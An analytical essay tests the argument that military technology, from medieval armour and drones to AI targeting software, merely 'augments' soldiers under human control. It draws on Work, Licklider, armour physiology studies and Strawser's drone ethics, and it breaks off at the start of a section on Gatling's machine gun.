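# Human augmentation as a justification for military technology, from armour to AI

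## What is claimed when a weapon is said to extend its user

Armies and arms makers have long defended new equipment on the ground that it extends what a soldier can do while a human keeps control and responsibility. They have made this case for armour, machine guns, stimulant drugs, bombsights and drones, and they now make it for artificial intelligence. This defence, which can be called the augmentation argument, is used to argue that a military device is acceptable, or even that a state owes it to its soldiers.

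Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, summed up the argument at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 May 2016. He was explaining the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon plan to use new technology, above all AI, to make up for the numbers and growing technical skill of Russia and China. Most people who heard him on the subject thought of the Terminator films, in which machines hunt humans, but he had in mind Iron Man, the comic-book engineer who flies in a powered suit with the help of a software assistant, JARVIS. Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* reported that he wanted machines to assist people in a way that leaves "the human … still in control in all matters" and makes the person "much more powerful and much more capable".

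The image combines two kinds of help. Iron Man's suit adds force to movements he has already chosen, while JARVIS tells him what is out there and what he might do about it. Work separated the two when he listed the parts of his strategy. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he gave the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which assembles a view in every direction for the pilot, as an example of "human-machine collaboration", and put wearable electronics and exoskeletons under "assisted human operations". He explained at the Atlantic Council that collaboration means using a computer to help a human make better decisions, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016). Saying that a machine improves someone's decisions is a larger claim than saying that a suit makes them stronger, and the word "augmentation" covers both.

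### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The device adds to what its user can do (the capacity premise).
2. The user still controls it (the control premise).
3. Because the user controls it, the user still answers for what it does (the responsibility premise).
4. Armed forces and the public accepted similar devices before (the precedent premise).

The modest conclusion is that the new device is acceptable too, and a stronger one is that the state owes it to the people it sends to fight. British and German defence planners came close to the stronger conclusion in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), which says there may be a moral obligation to augment people where this protects them from a new threat. The joint study is not official policy in either country.

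The steps in this argument support one another less firmly than they appear to. Control implies responsibility only if the control is fairly strong. A person who can in principle stop a machine, but has neither the time nor the information to judge whether he should, has only weak control, and it would be harsh to blame him on that basis alone. The premise about precedent assumes both that the new device resembles the old ones in whatever respect made them acceptable and that people were right to accept them. Each later section tests one or more of the four premises, using cases that range from armour to software that proposes targets.

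Work's own speeches show how much can depend on the control premise. In Brussels in April 2016, in his *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he promised that AI would serve "only to empower humans" and that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force. He then described sixty missiles arriving at once, more than any person could sort out. In that case, he said, the human makes the decision and the machine follows its program. He did not say which decision he meant; presumably it is the decision to switch the system on. The promise was also conditional. *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) reports that a month earlier Work had warned of a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and hinted that American policy could change in response. A defender of the argument can reply that a missile is an object, and that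 shooting one down is very different from choosing a person to kill. That is fair, and Work drew the same distinction. But it means that the human is "in control in all matters" only when there is time, and only while rivals also limit what they delegate to machines.

### Extension, substitution and enhancement

In this report, an extension is a device that adds to what its user can do while the user still supplies the aim and the judgment. A substitution is a device that does a task that a person used to do. An enhancement is a change to the soldier's own body or mind, by drugs, implants or genes, rather than equipment the soldier can take off.

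Other writers define these terms differently, and the Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* notes that the field has no agreed definition. The British and German planners define human augmentation as any use of science and technology that improves human performance, temporarily or permanently. They call it optimisation if it brings a person up to their biological limit and enhancement if it takes them past it. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore counts binoculars and night-vision goggles as enhancement, but usually counts laser eye surgery as optimisation, even though it is permanent and invasive. In this report, the goggles are an extension, and the surgery is an enhancement because it changes the body.

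The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020), which the armed forces ministry requested, covers only what crosses the "body barrier". This includes implants and wakefulness drugs such as modafinil. It leaves out weapons, virtual-reality headsets, the cockpits from which crews fly drones, and exoskeletons that need no surgery. When the ministry made the opinion public in December 2020, the minister, Florence Parly, told an audience that France said yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation.

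The two defence officials chose the same superhero for different reasons. Parly contrasted him with a man whose body has changed, while Work contrasted him with a machine that has nobody inside. A device can therefore pass Parly's test and fail Work's, since a headset that leaves the body unchanged may still replace its wearer's judgement. The Defence Ethics Committee noted that the digital tools around a soldier might alter his discernment, but it called this a different kind of problem and left it for possible later work. Among the augmentations it did examine, it asked for a ban on any cognitive augmentation that would affect a soldier's free will when firing. The control premise therefore applies to pills and implants as much as to software.

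A spear is an easy case of extension rather than substitution. The thrower picks the target and the moment, and although he cannot call the spear back, very little can change before it lands.

A guide dog is harder to classify. Its owner decides where to go, and the dog deals with kerbs and other people on the pavement. A well-trained dog will even refuse its owner's command to step into traffic. The dog extends its owner's reach through the city, but it also substitutes for the owner's eyes and, for seconds at a time, for the owner's judgment. Few people object, partly because a dog's mistake mostly harms the person who chose to rely on it, whereas a weapon's mistake harms somebody else.

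An autopilot that holds a course and an altitude substitutes for the pilot at that task. Over the whole flight it extends the pilot, who chose the course and can now fly further without tiring. Both descriptions are correct, because whether a device substitutes for its user or extends them depends on the task considered. A salesman who wants to call a device an extension can therefore usually do so by defining the task broadly enough.

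A landmine greatly increases what a small force can do, so it fully satisfies the capacity premise. The soldier who lays it chooses the field and leaves. Whoever steps on it sets it off, perhaps years later, and nobody judges at that moment whether that person is an enemy or a farmer. The mine substitutes for a sentry, but it cannot check who is coming as a sentry would. The capacity premise alone therefore does not show that a weapon extends its user.

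Work's list of civilian precedents moves from one category to the other. In Brussels he began with cruise control, which keeps a speed that the driver has set. He went on to alarms that warn of an obstacle or a drift out of lane and leave the driver to act. His last example was the button for automatic parking, and he joked that drivers close their eyes and trust the car to make the necessary decisions. He presented all of these as authority that a driver delegates to a car, though in the last one the car does the driving for the length of the manoeuvre.

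### Tools as extended organs

Philosophers have tried for well over a century to say what it means for a tool to extend a person. Philip Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, reviews the main attempts and adds his own. In the earliest, the German philosopher Ernst Kapp argued in 1877 that people unconsciously copy their own organs when they make things. A hook copies a crooked finger, a bowl copies a cupped hand, and a telegraph cable copies the nerves. In the 1960s the media theorist Marshall McLuhan compared tools to the body by function rather than shape, arguing that a tool increases the power or speed of something the body already does. Spears and knives extend hands, nails and teeth, and the radio is a long-distance ear. He also thought that each extension numbs the faculty it extends, and that people who rely too heavily on their tools become "servomechanisms"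 to them, parts that respond to the machine's signals.

Brey objects to Kapp's account because fishing nets and aeroplanes don't look like any organ, and to McLuhan's because electric light and explosives do nothing that any organ does even weakly. His own thesis, which is more modest and harder to refute, is that people start with a body and a mind as their means of carrying out their intentions, and every artefact adds to those means.

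The drawback of this thesis is its breadth. A telescope works together with the eye, while a car makes the legs redundant for the journey, and both are extensions on Brey's account. Replacement is one way a tool can extend someone, so the contrast between extension and substitution, on which Work's speech relies heavily, disappears. Other people can be extensions too. A landlord who hires an expert to work out how much rice to plant has extended his own mind, and a king who commands thousands of labourers has extended himself enormously. By the same reasoning, an army extends its general and a landmine extends whoever laid it. The account is attractive as a general theory of tools, but it gives no reason to approve of a particular weapon, because it applies to all of them, and Brey did not offer it as one. He thought it should prompt people to ask whether an extension fits what they most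 deeply want and whose intentions it serves.

His survey includes an older claim by the philosopher David Rothenberg that technology can extend only the faculties people understand in mechanical terms. Rothenberg excluded judgment and morality from these. If he was right, software, including AI, cannot extend a commander's judgment about whom to strike, though it can inform that judgment or do something else in its place.

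### Licklider's test

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960), an American psychologist and early thinker about computing, wrote that the human operator in the man-machine systems of the past supplied "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion". The machinery extended first the arm and then the eye. He did not define these four nouns, but a plain reading is that the operator starts the action, steers it, puts the pieces of information together, and sets the standard for success. He called this arrangement "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed from an earlier writer.

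By 1960, he thought, some engineers had reversed the arrangement. They had tried to build fully automatic systems, had fallen short, and had left people to do whatever they could not feasibly automate. The people who remained were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". The two kinds of system can look alike from outside, since each has a person at a console and a machine that does impressive things, but they differ in whether the person or the machine fills the gaps left by the other.

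The four nouns offer a quick way to classify hard cases. A spearman supplies everything they name. A pilot using autopilot hands over some of the direction. A soldier who lays a mine supplies the initiative when he lays it but nothing when it explodes.

Licklider hoped for a third arrangement, which he named symbiosis. People would set the goals and criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for a decision. His evidence was a rough study of one subject, himself. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. Worse, the effort required had influenced what he chose to study. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, but anyone who has done staff work will recognise the problem, and a commander whose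 officers spend most of the day compiling reports has good reason to want software to do it. This remains the best case for the capacity premise where AI is concerned.

He also had war in mind, and one of his examples was an attempt to direct a battle with a computer of the day, which would have returned its answer a week after the battle ended. He expected machines eventually to outdo the brain in most of its functions, and cited a study group's estimate that machine thinking would have military significance by about 1980. He thought the period when people and computers worked best together might last ten years or five hundred.

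In Brussels, Work used Licklider's word when he spoke of "human-machine symbiosis". But Work's guarantee of control belongs to the older picture of the mechanically extended man, in which the machine does none of the thinking. The guarantee is harder to give under symbiosis. Licklider expected that in many operations the contributions of person and machine would blend so completely that nobody could separate them neatly. His example was a computer that recommends a course of action its user already felt inclined to take. If nobody can tell afterwards whose idea it was, we can no longer infer that the user is responsible from the claim that the user was in control.

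In military use, a decision-support system is software that gathers and sorts information, or proposes targets and plans, for a human who decides. Such systems range from software that puts reports from several sensors on one map to software that gives an officer a ranked list of targets.

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through checking and approving it, to striking it and assessing the result. Soldiers call part of it "find, fix, finish", and Work told his Brussels audience that machines could help in each of those steps. A promise that a human will always decide on lethal force reserves only the approval step for a human. An officer may still give that approval after software has found the possible target, assembled the evidence and ranked it above the others. In Licklider's terms, the officer has then lost the integration, and may also have lost part of the criterion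 if the ranking reflects a standard he did not set and cannot inspect.

Work recognised some of this. According to Breaking Defense, he doubted that the best commander would be one who always listens to the machine, and he wanted young officers to learn never to assume that the computer is right. The advice is sound, but it makes the control premise depend on training and character, which vary, as well as on the design of the system.

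### People as the weakest link

The British and German planners argue for augmenting soldiers because people are central to war and are also its "weakest link". People get hungry, tired, scared and confused. Commanders receive more data than they can absorb, events in one place affect others almost at once, and some missiles fly at a mile per second, too fast for anyone to make the crucial decisions unaided. The planners say people have always made weapons to fight better and armour to protect themselves. They present gene editing and brain implants as a continuation of that practice, which is the precedent premise in its broadest form.

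However, the "weakest link" claim supports two opposite policies, strengthening the human operator or removing them. Fatigue and slowness are reasons to provide a stimulant or a better display, but they are equally reasons to build a machine that needs no operator. The planners favour keeping the human because they also believe that people are still better at general judgment. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly overrode an automated warning of an American missile attack. He was valuable because he did not act as an efficient part of the system. He hardly needed more speed, and it is unclear whether a closer connection between his brain and the computer would have helped him.

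The planners also saw that augmentation could unsettle the responsibility premise. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that a commander who orders a subordinate to take a stimulant known to impair decisions might bear some liability for the harm that follows, and that a soldier on trial might blame, truthfully or not, an augmentation that his superiors ordered. In both cases the augmentation adds capacity but makes it harder to say who is responsible for its use. The planners thought governments would probably decide the matter by national interest rather than ethics.

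### From the horse to the tank

The fullest recent defence of the precedent premise is a 2025 essay published by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. It opens by comparing the loads soldiers carry. A Roman legionary in full kit carried about 45 kilograms, roughly the same as an American soldier today, while British and South Korean soldiers carry about 40. Equipment has become lighter and more precise, and armies have responded by giving each soldier more to do. The essay concludes that military technology replaces other technology and leaves the human role in place. When tanks replaced horses, cavalrymen moved into tanks and took on a wider range of tasks. On this view, AI will likewise widen soldiers' tasks without replacing them, and those who argue over whether humans or machines should be in command have misread the history.

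The cavalry example is good, perhaps better than the essay makes it. A horse has a will of its own and can refuse a jump, so by Licklider's test a rider supplied less of the direction than the crew of an early tank, which had no will. The tank added capacity and, if anything, gave its users more control.

But the example works because a tank makes no judgments. The continuity thesis is about roles, and a role can survive while someone or something else takes over the judgments it involves. The constant load has the same limitation. It probably reflects how much a person can carry and still be fit to fight, so it would stay at 45 kilograms even if every soldier took orders from a computer.

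Civilian work already offers examples. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) describes Amazon's warehouses, where software decides which goods to send and tells workers through handheld devices what to fetch and from where. The software also has goods stored wherever this saves time, so the workers could not find them without it. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes that an algorithm assigns, while sensors monitor their speed and driving. Because people still do the lifting and driving, a historian who counted roles would record no substitution.

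Sparrow and Henschke chose their title in response to Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons who compared teams of people and machines to the centaur, which has a human head on a horse's body. They expect many teams to resemble the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, because AI has advanced faster at planning and sorting than robots have at walking through mud or clearing a building. Software can therefore take over a headquarters' work sooner than an infantryman's. Their forecast relies on workplaces where nobody is trying to deceive or destroy the software, but it only has to be possible to serve as an objection to the continuity thesis.

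The Internet Governance Project essay avoids the difficulty partly by its choice of examples. At the tactical level, it recommends using AI for training, in simulated battles that expose soldiers to many situations before they face one in combat. This is augmentation by any definition, since the soldier enters combat with better-prepared judgment and no machine assisting him. The essay also holds that AI can neither replace human strategists nor meaningfully augment them. Even if accepted in full, the essay gives little reason to approve of software that proposes targets during a war.

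Sparrow and Henschke argue that as fighting speeds up, handing some functions of command to AI will help to prevent deaths from friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive, so there will often be an ethical imperative to put soldiers under a machine's direction. This should trouble defenders of the augmentation argument more than the warehouses do, because the concern for soldiers that turns an acceptable device into one the state owes them is here a reason to give up the control premise.

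## Armour and the duty to protect soldiers

Armour is the easiest case for the augmentation argument. The wearer does all the aiming and judging, so the control and responsibility premises hold without difficulty. Few people would deny that a state owes some protection to soldiers it sends to face weapons, so armour is the device most likely to support the stronger conclusion, that the state owes the device to its troops. However, physiologists who have tested people in armour have found that the capacity premise holds only in part.

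### Plate armour on a treadmill

Askew, Formenti and Minetti measured how much extra energy people use when they move in late medieval armour. They tested four men who regularly perform in replica armour for visitors to the Royal Armouries in Leeds. Each man wore his own custom-made suit, based on English, Milanese or German armour of the mid to late fifteenth century. The suits averaged 35 kilograms, or 44 per cent of the wearer's body weight, while field armour of that time typically weighed 30 to 50 kilograms. The men walked and ran on a treadmill, with and without armour, while a portable analyser recorded the oxygen they used. The researchers subtracted what each man used while standing still and divided the rest by his speed to get the energy he needed to cover a metre.

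Walking in armour took 2.1 to 2.3 times as much energy as walking without it, and running took 1.9 times as much, though the armour made the men only about 1.4 times as heavy. In earlier experiments, heavy backpacks increased the energy used in walking by about 70 per cent and in running by about 50 per cent, so weight alone does not explain the increase with armour.

Part of the explanation is where the weight sits. A backpack rests on the trunk, but a man in armour has to swing the steel on his legs forward at every step, and Askew and colleagues estimated that this raised the power needed to move the legs by 63 per cent. The men also breathed faster in armour but no more deeply, as people do when something tight binds the chest. Formenti said that in armour "you feel breathless as soon as you begin to move around", according to the Royal Society's *Battle weary* (2011). From their measurements,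 the researchers calculated that a 38-year-old who could keep up 2.7 metres per second without armour could manage only 1.7, a brisk walk, while wearing it. They suggested that such exhaustion may have contributed to the French defeat at Agincourt in 1415.

In *Range of motion and energy cost of locomotion*, a Swiss team of historians and movement scientists, Jaquet, Bonnefoy Mazure and colleagues, disputed both the earlier figure and its application to Agincourt. The replicas used in the earlier study copied armour from at least two generations after the battle. The Swiss team tested one man, who had trained for years in the techniques of fifteenth-century combat manuals, in a fitted harness weighing 39.8 kilograms. His oxygen consumption at a given walking speed rose by 66 per cent. They think fit explains some of the difference between the two results, because they laced the leg plates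 to a tailored undergarment instead of hanging them from a modern belt. Some of the difference is probably due to the calculation, since their figure appears to include the oxygen a man uses just to stand, which makes the percentage increase smaller.

Their subject lost little movement that a fighter would have wanted. He lost the most, 66 degrees, in swinging his arm up and down, but raising an arm that far exposes the armpit, which was a favourite target. The manuals are also indirect evidence that armour worked. They teach the armoured fighter to hold his sword with one hand on the blade and thrust at the gaps in his opponent's plates, because swinging the edge at steel achieved very little. Nearly half of the techniques aim to throw the opponent to the ground.

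### Eleven hours in bronze

In 1960 archaeologists found a suit of bronze armour, about 3,500 years old, in a tomb near the Greek village of Dendra. It looks so cumbersome that some scholars thought it was ceremonial. In *Analysis of Greek prehistoric combat in full body armour*, Flouris, Petmezas and colleagues (2024) tested whether anybody could fight in it for a whole day. They worked out a day's fighting from the *Iliad*, checked it against other scholarship, and had thirteen Greek marines perform it in a 23-kilogram replica. The day ran from seven in the morning until almost six in the evening. The marines fought on foot, against chariots and from chariots, in short bursts with rests in between. They ate bread, goat's cheese, olives, onions and honey, and drank wine.

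All thirteen finished. Their heart rates reached 166 beats per minute, their core temperatures stayed below 38 degrees, and their grip strength and reaction times did not change significantly over the day. By the end they were very tired, with sore shoulders and with sore feet from fighting barefoot.

This result is compatible with the treadmill study. Flouris and colleagues tested whether the strain was tolerable, while Askew and colleagues measured how large it was, and a fit person can tolerate a large strain. The bronze suit was also a third lighter than the steel ones, and its wearers could rest. The main weakness of the Greek study is that its script came from the *Iliad*, a poem that took shape over centuries, and the marines who followed it were not in mortal danger. Even so, the poem gives some idea of why a warrior would carry the weight. Of the 152 encounters that the researchers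 counted in it, 53 per cent end with a single fatal move, and the chest is among fighters' most common targets.

### Modern vests and loads

Modern armour is made of better materials, but soldiers still trade mobility for protection. *The Impact of Load Carriage on Measures of Power and Agility* (Joseph, Wiley and colleagues, 2018) reviewed fourteen studies of soldiers and police officers carrying armour and other equipment. The load slowed people down in all four studies that timed a 30-metre sprint, and in every test that began with the person lying flat, as a soldier under fire often has to. In one study a load of under eight kilograms reduced jump height by 13 per cent, and in another 16 kilograms reduced it by 27 per cent. However, almost ten kilograms of protective equipment did not significantly reduce performance in one drill that combined sprinting, side-stepping and running backwards.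 Most of the studies were of only fair quality, partly because participants always knew whether they were wearing a heavy vest.

Vitali, Cain and colleagues (2019), in *Body-worn IMU array reveals effects of load on performance*, sent 22 student cadets and athletes over an outdoor course of ten obstacles modelled on a US Marine Corps course. Each ran it four times wearing motion sensors: twice without added weight, once in a vest weighing 15 per cent of their body weight and once in a vest weighing 30 per cent. On eight of the ten obstacles, performance fell as the load rose. Armour also still affects breathing. In a trial of sixteen Indian soldiers described in *The impact of body armor on physical performance of law enforcement personnel*, an 11-kilogram vest raised heart rate and oxygen use and reduced lung function.

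None of this shows that soldiers would be safer without armour. Joseph and colleagues infer that the added weight may put wearers at greater risk of injury or death, which is plausible for somebody running to cover. But the trials measured sprint times and jumps, not wounds, so they left out the protection a vest gives when a bullet or fragment hits it. To decide how much armour a soldier should wear, a commander would need to compare the hits it stops with the extra hits a slower soldier takes. The answer will differ between a gunner in a vehicle and a patrol climbing a mountain.

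The capacity premise is therefore true of armour, with a qualification. Armour makes a person better able to survive being hit but less able to run, jump, breathe and keep going. The same person receives the benefit and bears most of the burden, which makes the trade-off easy to accept. When the argument from protection is extended to other weapons, the benefit and most of the burden no longer fall on the same person.

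### The principle of unnecessary risk

In a 2010 article, "Moral Predators", the philosopher Bradley Strawser, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, turned the intuition behind armour into a general duty, which he called the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to accomplish a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate the demands of justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. Such a risk is allowed only if it helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Olsthoorn (2022) quotes the principle in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*.

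Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, sets out how Strawser gets from this principle to drones:

1. If our goal is morally justified, we must minimise the risk to our soldiers in pursuing it, as long as we can do so without sacrificing some greater value.
2. Using a drone in place of conventional forces usually reduces the risk to our soldiers.
3. Using a drone in place of conventional forces usually does not sacrifice any greater value.
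4. So using drones is sometimes obligatory.

Jenkins defends the first premise by arguing that a police department with a bomb-disposal robot would be wrong to send a person to defuse a bomb instead. The example is convincing, and it shows that the principle depends little on the kind of equipment. A vest, a robot and a drone all let people achieve a goal with less danger to themselves. Strawser presents the drone as the latest step in a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". This is the augmentation argument's precedent premise, restated in terms of safety.

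However, the doubtful premise is different for armour and for drones. For armour it is the second, since a vest can be heavy enough to get its wearer killed, so the principle cannot oblige a commander to issue the thickest plates available. The third premise is almost automatically true, because a vest does nothing to anyone else. For drones, the second premise is plainly true, because moving a pilot to another continent protects him from enemy fire. The third is doubtful because the drone kills people, and whether its use sacrifices a greater value depends on who they are and what would have happened otherwise.

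The second premise has still drawn some objections. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British drone crews, found that physical distance does not automatically detach them emotionally from what they do. Olsthoorn notes that they can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes to be wrong. Jenkins replies that this harm is surely smaller than what could happen to the crews of manned missions. *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024) raises a different worry, that a pilot who works from a base in the United States is a legitimate military target there, which gives the enemy a reason to attack inside the country. Neither point weakens the premise much. Strawser said that pilots could move closer to the fighting if working from home proved too strange for them, and they would still be much safer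 than in a cockpit over the target.

Some writers deny that fighting from a distance is comparable to wearing armour. An essay published by the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America accepts body protection but draws a moral distinction between shielding soldiers from an enemy who can shoot at them and putting them where the enemy cannot reach them. The difference is real, but it predates drones. Long-range artillery and cruise missiles already let soldiers kill people who cannot reach them, so anyone who considers drones wrong on this ground alone must also consider those weapons wrong.

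### Risk passed to civilians

The traditional ethics of war gives less weight to soldiers' safety than Strawser does. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011), soldiers may reasonably try to minimise their own risk, but they must accept more when the danger would otherwise pass to noncombatants, up to the point at which the mission would fail. On this view, preserving soldiers' lives is justified mainly by the need to complete the mission and is not an obligation in itself.

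The political theorist Michael Walzer wrote the best-known version of the demanding half of this tradition. Just war theory had long allowed attacks that kill civilians as a side effect, provided that the deaths are unintended and proportionate to the military gain. Walzer thought these conditions too weak, and argued that soldiers must also try to reduce civilian deaths and must accept risk to themselves in doing so.

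The Kosovo war of 1999 is the standard example of the opposite practice, which the sociologist Martin Shaw calls risk transfer. NATO lost nobody to enemy fire, while about 500 civilians died. About 35 per cent of the bombs and missiles were guided, and the military ethicist Martin Cook observed that they would have been more precise still if the aircraft had flown lower. NATO kept the aircraft high to protect the pilots, which increased the risk to civilians.

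Strawser replies that drones remove this conflict. With nobody on board, a drone can fly low and slowly and watch before it fires. Its pilot, who is in no danger, has less reason to shoot in fear, and officers and lawyers can review each decision. If this is true, a critic who insists on a manned aircraft is asking both the pilot and the people below to take more risk. Olsthoorn calls that option distinctly unsatisfying, since its only benefit would be to prove the pilot's valour. Strawser's logic is sound for this comparison between drones and manned aircraft, but how precise drones have been in practice is a separate question.

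The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, as Hall reports in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, objects to comparing drones with bombers. He thinks a drone should be judged against other ways of killing one chosen person. The Predator drone's Hellfire missile kills within about 15 metres, while a grenade kills within about three. A soldier with a grenade would endanger fewer bystanders but be in far more danger himself, so on this comparison the drone transfers risk from soldiers to bystanders. Walzer argues that good air strikes need information from the ground, which is dangerous to collect. A force that avoids this danger too may end up relying on informants who use its strikes to settle private scores.

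A third comparison is between a drone strike and no attack. Olsthoorn notes that the United States has used drones for killings in Pakistan and Yemen, where it would not have sent manned aircraft. In such cases the drone does not protect a pilot, because none would have been sent, and every civilian the strike kills is an additional death.

Strawser's principle, as he wrote it, can accommodate all of these objections. He qualified it with the demands of justice, the state of the world and the words "other things being equal", so nobody has a duty to use a drone that wrongly shifts danger onto civilians. He also concedes that armies should not use drones if studies show that local people despise them as cowardly and are harder to win over as a result. Olsthoorn gives a reason to take this concession seriously, citing a Pakistani Taliban commander who said that every strike brought him three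 or four recruits for suicide attacks, mostly relatives of the dead. These qualifications make the principle hard to refute, but they also mean that it does not establish a duty to use a particular weapon until somebody has shown that other things are equal.

### Making it easier to go to war

A state that risks no soldiers may fight more often. Van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, argues that casualties make the public ask whether a war is worth fighting, and that without them people have less reason to ask. His example is the 2011 intervention in Libya, which needed no troops on the ground and which President Obama announced without seeking approval from Congress. The American drone campaign in Pakistan fits this argument. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, reports 36 strikes there in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. It is hard to imagine the United States sending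 commandos on 122 raids instead, but the figures do not prove that strikes increased because drones kept soldiers safe, since a new president had taken office and the war in neighbouring Afghanistan was growing.

Strawser admits that drones could make unjust wars more likely, but he argues that this prediction is too uncertain to justify deliberately exposing soldiers to avoidable danger. Jenkins goes further and says that a lower threshold for going to war is sometimes welcome, since a politically easier way to intervene in Rwanda in 1994 might have prevented a genocide.

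The example of armour helps to support part of Strawser's answer. If a legislator proposed sending troops without vests so that the government would think harder before going to war, most people would find the proposal repugnant even if the reasoning was correct, because it uses the danger to soldiers to control politicians. If it is wrong to withhold vests for this purpose, it seems wrong to withhold drones for the same purpose.

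The analogy is limited, however, because armour reduces the danger to soldiers without removing it. American soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq wore body armour and still died in their thousands, so the wars remained politically difficult. A weapon that removes that difficulty may change which wars a government considers. The principle of unnecessary risk doesn't address that choice, because it applies only when the goal is already good. The obligation to remove soldiers from danger is much less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective (The Brooklyn Rail, 2016). A commander in a justified war could therefore have a duty to use the drones he has, even though a parliament that distrusts its future governments has a reason not to buy them.

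### The licence to kill

The most radical objection is that killing without risk may not count as fighting. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued this in a 2002 essay on what he called the paradox of riskless warfare, and the ethicist Neil Renic later examined the argument at book length. Kaempf sets out the reasoning in detail in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*.

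In civil life killing is normally a crime, and most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. They did not start the war, and their states sent them to fight. On this account, soldiers may kill one another because each threatens the other and so acts in self-defence. The theory has the advantage of explaining why soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians or prisoners, who threaten nobody. But if the permission to kill depends on mutual danger, a side that removes all danger to itself loses that permission. Its enemies are then like civilians in one respect, since they cannot hurt the people who are killing them.

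Kaempf accepts that every army seeks an advantage and that perfect symmetry has hardly ever existed. He requires only that the risk be mutual across the whole conflict, so a sniper who shoots from safety is no problem if his army is in danger elsewhere. Kaempf thinks that American warfare began to fail this test in the 1990s, and that Kosovo, where no American died in combat, was the extreme case. He counts only 31 American combat deaths between the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 and President Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech six weeks later. The later years of that war fit his account less well, since 4,422 American military personnel had died in Iraq by August 2012.

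Strawser answers that a soldier with a just cause has no duty to share the danger with an unjust enemy, and that there is "no chivalrous reason" for him to fight fair. This reply rests on a different theory of why killing in war is permissible, in which a soldier becomes liable to attack by taking part in an unjust war, whether or not he endangers the person who shoots him. The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives the example of sleeping soldiers in a war of aggression. They threaten nobody while asleep, but their victims may attack them to prevent what they will do when they wake.

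The dispute about drones is largely about these two theories. Strawser's side has the stronger argument on whether shared danger creates the permission to kill. If it did, a general could make his killings legitimate by exposing some of his own troops to danger for no military purpose, which seems unlikely to improve anything for the people they kill. Even van der Linden, who wants an international ban on armed drones, thinks the arguments that riskless killing is inherently wrong are largely inadequate. His own case rests partly on the long surveillance that lets operators come to know a target as a person before they kill him.

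Kahn and Kaempf's position is stronger in practice. Strawser's permission applies only to the side with the just cause, and nearly every government believes it is that side. A rule based on mutual danger does not depend on whether each army thinks its cause is just. Kahn concluded that a force which faces no danger is doing something closer to policing, and should have to show that the particular people it kills are guilty of something. One can accept that demand for evidence without accepting his account of why soldiers may kill. The burden of meeting it falls mainly on the person or system that selects the targets.

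### Protection and software that selects targets

Strawser did not intend his principle to cover weapons that act without a human. He recommended that Western nations ban them, and he told UConn Today in *Zeroing in on Drones* that "you need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible". A decision-support system that proposes targets to an officer meets this requirement, at least on paper. Even so, extending the duty from vests to drones, and from drones to targeting software, requires more premises than the slogan about protecting soldiers contains.

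One missing premise concerns who becomes safer. A drone keeps a pilot out of the sky over the target, but software that ranks suspected militants usually does work that analysts would otherwise do at desks, in little danger. The software may protect other soldiers indirectly, for example by finding a rocket launcher minutes before it fires on a base. A defender of the software then has to show that it finds such threats sooner or more reliably than people do, that the army acts on the warnings, and that fewer of its soldiers die as a result. Where the targets pose no immediate threat to anyone on the army's own side, Jenkins's second premise is false, and the principle of unnecessary risk gives no reason to use the system.

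The duty also applies only to protecting someone who is already engaged in a justified act, and only if the protection does not interfere with that person's ability to act justly. A vest easily meets the second condition because it does not influence whom its wearer shoots. Targeting software does influence this, because it helps officers judge whether a person is a legitimate target, and whether a strike is just depends heavily on that judgment. Before defenders of the software can recommend it as a safer way to carry out a justified strike, they need evidence that officers who use it choose targets at least as well as officers who do not.

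He could instead argue that better information will spare civilians whom a tired or frightened analyst would have misidentified. That may be a good argument, but it rests on Walzer's duty of care towards civilians, not Strawser's duty towards soldiers, and the history of armour cannot support it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, offer a framework that covers both groups. They defend even some fully autonomous weapons, and they hold that the crucial moral question is whether a technology redistributes risk fairly. To apply this test to targeting software, an army would have to know how the software changes the danger to its own troops, enemy fighters and bystanders. Nobody needed such an account for armour, because a knight would notice before anyone else if his breastplate was too heavy.

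## Guns that let one soldier do the work of many

Richard Gatling, who invented the first practical machine gun, thought it would protect soldiers by making it unnecessary to send most of them to the battlefield. In a letter of 15 June 1877, he recalled living in Indianapolis in the early months of the American Civil War and watching troops leave for the front and come home wounded, sick or dead. Most of the deaths were from sickness and exposure. It occurred to him that a fast enough gun could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred", which would largely "supersede the necessity of large armies" and spare men from fighting and disease. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun*, an article from the late 1950s, quotes the passage at length.

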